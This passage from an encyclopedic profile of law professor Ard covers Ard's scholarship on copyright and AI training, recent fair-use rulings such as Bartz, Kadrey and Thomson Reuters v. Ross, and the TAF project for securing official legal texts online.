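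Ard thinks such concentration is one of the problems that fair use cannot solve, however courts rule. Ard wants lawmakers to consider copyright together with other ways of promoting the arts, limiting misuse of generative tools and confronting the technology's capacity to consolidate power. Ard also raised concerns about power in an earlier paper, *The Not-so-great Transformation*, writing that the law "now facilitates corporate surveillance and manipulation on a global scale".

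Unlike fair-use litigation, remedies outside copyright would help artists whose work no developer copied. They also depend more on politics, because public arts funding must be renewed in each year's budget, while a copyright owner can sue without anyone's approval.

### Charlesworth against fair use and Lee for it

Charlesworth (2025), a former general counsel of the U.S. Copyright Office, thinks the AI companies lose under the existing test because all four factors weigh against them. Charlesworth observes that the companies' supporters rely on a handful of technology cases. These include a case about Google's book scanning, a similar one about a searchable library of scanned books, and *Sega v. Accolade*, in which a game company copied Sega's code to learn how to make cartridges that ran on Sega's console.

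Ard's distinction suggests one reason those precedents may not extend to generative AI. The book-search tools gave people facts about where words appeared, and Accolade needed the console's technical requirements. Neither use drew its value from an author's creative choices. A developer could claim the same protection for a model that learns facts and conventions, but would have a harder time if the model's appeal comes from the expressive qualities of the books or pictures it learned from.

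*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (Lee 2025) argues the opposite. It traces the use of large, diverse datasets to university researchers, who found that models improved when trained on more, and more varied, material. Lee concludes that training has a transformative purpose of its own, and rejects the theory that competition from AI-made works should count against fair use. The history is evidence that developers wanted varied data for technical reasons, not simply free books. It is weaker evidence about a commercial model built years later, since a company can use a research technique to compete with the writers whose books it copied. Ard's point about unsettled purpose applies here, because researchers' reasons for inventing a technique do not determine how people will use it.

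Charlesworth and Lee disagree about the outcome, but both think courts can reach one with the established factors. Ard's argument implies that judges cannot apply those factors sensibly to AI until they decide which markets copyright owners are entitled to.

### The Bartz and Kadrey rulings

Ard's article went online on May 30, 2025. In late June, two federal judges in California issued the first rulings on whether training large language models on copyrighted books is fair use. Ard could not have taken these rulings into account, so any comparison between them and the article's test is an interpretation from outside the article.

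In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors against the maker of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but ruled against Anthropic over pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but did not treat the unlawful source of the books as decisive. Ard's distinction between kinds of value does not depend on where the copies came from, so it offers little help with piracy, the issue that cost Anthropic most.

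Lee criticized Alsup's emphasis on lawful copies for favoring rich companies. Anthropic had spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning books, which start-ups and university researchers could not easily do.

The judges also disagreed about market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI-made books could reduce sales of human-written ones without copying any of them. Bruni recounts that Alsup thought this too speculative and noted that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude's outputs were substantially similar to their books. Chhabria took the theory seriously and ruled for Meta on this point only because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence. He predicted that market dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor", in a passage quoted in Illusion of More's *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*.

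Chhabria and Ard describe nearly the same harm but draw different conclusions from it. Chhabria treats it as a reason to deny fair use. Ard would object that a model trained on licensed books could flood the market too. Ard's test would also require judges to ask what attracted the readers. A model that produces passable romances from the genre's stock characters and plots exploits tropes, so human romance writers could lose much of their income without having a claim.

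That is closer to Alsup's result, though not to his reasoning. Alsup looked for similarity between the outputs and the plaintiffs' books. A developer who trains a model on good novels so that it will write well may be exploiting authorial value even if no output resembles any of them. Bruni's similar concern, called "value extraction", is that training may take expressive value from works without replenishing the incentive to create more. Under Ard's test, Anthropic and Meta could still have lost, depending on what made the books useful to them.

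In June 2026, the 13 authors suing Meta asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, noting that judges had already disagreed on the question (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first U.S. appeals court ruling on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The case did not involve generative AI. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which are free of copyright. Ross trained it on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database.

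Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre v. ROSS Intelligence* (2026) describes how a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the passages they graded as "great" were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The trial judge found the copying of 2,243 headnotes so plain that no reasonable juror could dispute it.

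The Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, calling the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's purpose was easy to establish because it meant from the start to compete with Westlaw and advertised itself as an alternative. The problem of unsettled purpose, which Ard begins with, therefore hardly arose, though it would be more serious for a general-purpose model.

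Ard's test might have made the case harder. Much of a headnote's value comes from stating the law accurately, and Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own wording. Ross also showed its users only the opinions, not the headnotes. These facts suggest that Ross was exploiting non-authorial value. But the editors decide which points matter and how to make each one clear on its own, and the court found a "creative spark" in the result. A judge using Ard's test would have to decide how much of the headnotes' usefulness to Ross came from those choices.

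The same court had been more receptive to copying in April 2026, in a case about building standards. ASTM, a private organization, writes standards that governments incorporate into building codes, and the company UpCodes published them online. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the court thought this was probably fair use, even though UpCodes copied word for word, because it served the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is. The decision also fits Ard's distinction. People need to read a standard once it is law, and the value it gains from that need comes from the government's decision to adopt it.

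Reactions to the Ross ruling were predictably divided. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treated it as a warning to companies in the pending cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the court had harmed fair use and misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* expected litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. In those cases, the developer's purpose will often be less obvious than Ross's, and judges may have to decide which markets belong to authors.

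## Teaching, public projects and current role at Wisconsin

Ard started at Wisconsin as an assistant professor in 2018 and became an associate professor in July 2023. In 2025 Ard became associate dean for research and faculty development and director of the law school's Institute for Legal Studies. At American law schools, an associate dean for research usually mentors newer faculty and helps colleagues find funding and present their work. The institute supports research on law across several disciplines. Its work includes a summer program for early-career legal historians, named after Willard Hurst, whose manuscript on the automobile Ard co-edited. The law school's profile, whose newest entry dates from March 2026, lists Ard as associate dean and associate professor.

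Ard teaches copyright, technology law and a seminar called AI & the Law. The law school's students chose Ard as Classroom Teacher of the Year for 2020–2021.

### AI & the Law

The seminar covers copyright, data privacy and liability. Preston Schmitt, a writer for the alumni magazine On Wisconsin, sat in on it in spring 2025. Ard explains how developers train and design generative models, because legal disputes often depend on those decisions. Ard told Schmitt that the problems were hard but "not totally unprecedented". One student, who also worked as a software engineer, said the course offered ways to think about the questions but not all the answers.

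Ard uses two applications by the artist Kris Kashtanova to teach copyright registration. Copyright exists without registration, but the owner of an American work generally has to register it with the U.S. Copyright Office before suing for infringement. The Office registers only what a human created, so when a work was made with AI, it has to decide which parts a human created.

The first was a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kashtanova wrote the text, generated the pictures with the image model Midjourney, then cropped them and arranged them in panels. Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* describes the book's September 2022 registration as probably the first in the United States for a work made with generative AI. The Copyright Office began to cancel it a month later, after learning how Kashtanova had made the pictures. The replacement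 registration covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The Office reasoned that Midjourney's users lack "sufficient control" over the images to count as their authors, according to IPWatchdog's *The U.S. Copyright Office, GenAI, and the Advancement of Culture* (2025).

Kashtanova then applied to register a single picture, *Rose Enigma*, and this time started from a hand-drawn image. Kashtanova gave the drawing to another image model, Stable Diffusion, with a written prompt for qualities such as photorealism and cinematic lighting. The Office granted a registration limited to human work that is "clearly perceptible" in the finished picture and "separable from the non-human expression". Kashtanova therefore owns whatever a viewer can still see of the drawing, but not the lighting and texture that the model added.

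The two results differ because the artist's prompt leaves most of the picture to the model, while the artist's drawing can fix its outlines. The *Zarya* rule is fairly easy to apply, since anyone can tell the words from the pictures. The *Rose Enigma* rule could be much harder to use in a lawsuit, because the model has merged the drawing with its own additions and a judge would have to separate them.

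The Copyright Office took much the same position in a general report in January 2025. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, the report concluded, among other things, that prompts alone do not give enough control with "current generally available technology", which leaves room for a different answer if the tools change. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, the Supreme Court declined in March 2026 to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, who had named a machine as the author of a picture. That left in place a ruling that an author must be human, but it did not settle how much a human has to do. These cases concern rights in what a model produces, whereas "Copyright's Latent Space" is mainly about the works that developers copy to train it.

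### Securing the text of the law

Since 2023 Ard has been a principal investigator on "Defending the Supply Chain of Democracy", a four-year project to protect official legal texts online. The U.S. National Science Foundation gave the project $1.2 million. Ard's partners are Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, and the Open Law Library, a nonprofit whose software governments use to publish their laws. The NYU Tandon School of Engineering describes Cappos as the head of the project, while the University of Wisconsin Law School says it is helping to lead it.

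Cappos's group improves the security technology and builds new tools, and the Open Law Library provides the publishing platform. The two created the main system, The Archive Framework (TAF), in 2019. The Wisconsin group works on usability and the obstacles that keep governments from adopting the technology. Ard described the aim as systems that could withstand attacks by hostile states but that people without technical training could use.

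Ard and five co-authors wrote *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF*, the fullest account of TAF. Renata Vaderna, TAF's lead developer from 2021 to 2025, presented the paper at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) observe that many government websites give readers no way to check that a legal text is the one officials published. A bribed employee, or someone who steals an employee's password, could change a word of a statute on the server. An attacker could also delete the newest version, so that an old rule looks current, or change the date on which a rule took effect.

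The paper gives no example of anyone rewriting an American statute in this way. The incidents it cites, such as a 2021 ransomware attack on the Washington, D.C. police, mostly disrupted public systems or put sensitive records at risk. This is only mildly reassuring, since a careful alteration might go unnoticed.

TAF combines two existing tools, Git and The Update Framework (TUF). Programmers use Git to track changes to code. It saves each version of a set of files under an identifier computed from its contents and the version before it, so changing a comma in an old version would change its identifier and every later one. But whoever controls the server can replace the whole history. TUF protects software updates with digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It confirms only the latest version, but courts often need the law as it stood when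 the events in a case took place.

When a government changes its law, staff save the new text in one Git archive. They record the text's identifier in a second archive, where they can also add the dates that apply to it. Several people then sign the record, ideally with keys stored on separate hardware devices. A typical rule for the most important keys might require three of six holders to sign.

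To check the law, a reader starts with a copy of the second archive and confirms that it is genuine, either with the government or through a library that has already done so. TAF's software then checks, in order, that each record has enough valid signatures and follows properly from the one before. Next, it compares the identifiers in the records with the legal text the reader has downloaded. If they don't match, the software stops and keeps the last version that passed. A reader who wants the law of January 1, 2023, can look up the latest version whose signed dates cover that day.

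A successful check proves that the government approved the text and its dates, but not that either is correct. The checks run on a downloaded copy, so someone who only opens the website depends on others to run them.

Vaderna and colleagues evaluated TAF against seven attacks. It detected five, including forged records, altered dates and an attempt to pass off old law as new. The sixth deleted the newest versions from both archives, which produced an error message for anyone with an earlier copy but not for a first-time reader. TAF did not detect the seventh, in which the attacker held enough keys to sign as the government.

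The developers address deletion by having independent libraries and archives keep their own verified copies. This helps only if some of those copies are out of the attacker's reach. A government could press every institution in the country to alter its copy, leaving an accurate one only abroad, and TAF can't determine which is right. TAF's guarantees also extend only about ten years ahead for now, partly because Git still uses an aging method of computing identifiers by default.

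The system is fast enough for daily use. In tests on five governments' archives, it took 20.8 seconds to check 3,346 signed versions in the largest, from the City of San Mateo in California. Downloading and checking Washington, D.C.'s archive took almost four minutes, but the check took only 3.6 seconds of that. Adding San Mateo's 56,890 current files to TAF took less than five minutes, compared with about five hours for DSpace and two days for LOCKSS, two established systems for preserving digital documents. Those systems were not designed to take in so many small files, so the comparison is a poor measure of how well they do their usual work.

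There is less evidence on ease of use, the part of the project assigned to Wisconsin. The developers report that publishing staff received training and that some at first resisted letting outsiders read their archives, because access to older systems usually included the power to make changes. Staff also had to get used to correcting mistakes in a new version rather than erasing them. These are the developers' impressions, and a formal study of how clerks without technical training manage the keys was still in progress.

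Adoption has grown from seven jurisdictions in 2023 to fourteen. It is unclear how much Ard's group contributed to this growth, since four more governments were already preparing to join when the grant began. A separately funded program has also brought in eight tribal governments since 2020.

### Maryland's regulations

Maryland became the first state to use TAF when Governor Wes Moore announced a new website for the Code of Maryland Regulations on December 5, 2025, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Maryland Rolls Out New Faster COMAR Regulations Site* (2025). The code contains the rules that state agencies adopt on subjects such as child care and occupational licensing, but not statutes passed by the legislature. People consult it online more than 100,000 times a month.

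Much of the benefit comes from easier editing and research rather than protection from hackers. Staff had been editing Word documents, web pages and PDFs in as many as five places, with up to 500 changes in a busy period, officials told StateScoop in *Maryland becomes first state to adopt Open Law Library*. They now make each change once. Readers can compare current rules with older versions, which used to require a manual search. During the move, staff also fixed more than 400 formatting errors, some from the 1970s, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Maryland becomes first state to use NYU Tandon-developed technology to secure regulations*.

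Ard told StateScoop that people trusted printed law because nobody could easily alter enough copies to change what it said, but that most of those books sat in law libraries, law firms and government offices. Publishing the law online gives more people access to it, but they have less reason to trust the text. StateScoop reported after the launch that Maryland's printed code was still the official version, and according to the Maryland Division of State Documents' *COMAR Online* page, courts may rely only on the official text. A lawyer can therefore use TAF to prove that the online text is the one the state published, but would still need the printed code if the two differed.

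The NSF grant also covers earlier stages, so that officials could eventually show that a published law matches what legislators passed. The 2026 paper describes this work as a prototype.

### Robotics training and public remarks on AI

Ard is also a core faculty member of INTEGRATE, an NSF-funded program at Wisconsin that trains graduate students from several disciplines to study how robots will fit into future workplaces.

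Ard has occasionally commented publicly on AI issues other than copyright. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT. That August, Ard commented for an article in the Cap Times, a Madison newspaper, on whether lawyers can use such tools ethically.

On February 21, 2026, Ard led a discussion of AI's effects on law, economics and policy at a symposium held by the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative. Ard also moderated a panel there called "Where is AI Today", with state representatives Adam Neylon and Clinton Anderson and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. The University of Wisconsin Law School notice of the event does not attribute a position on AI risk to Ard.
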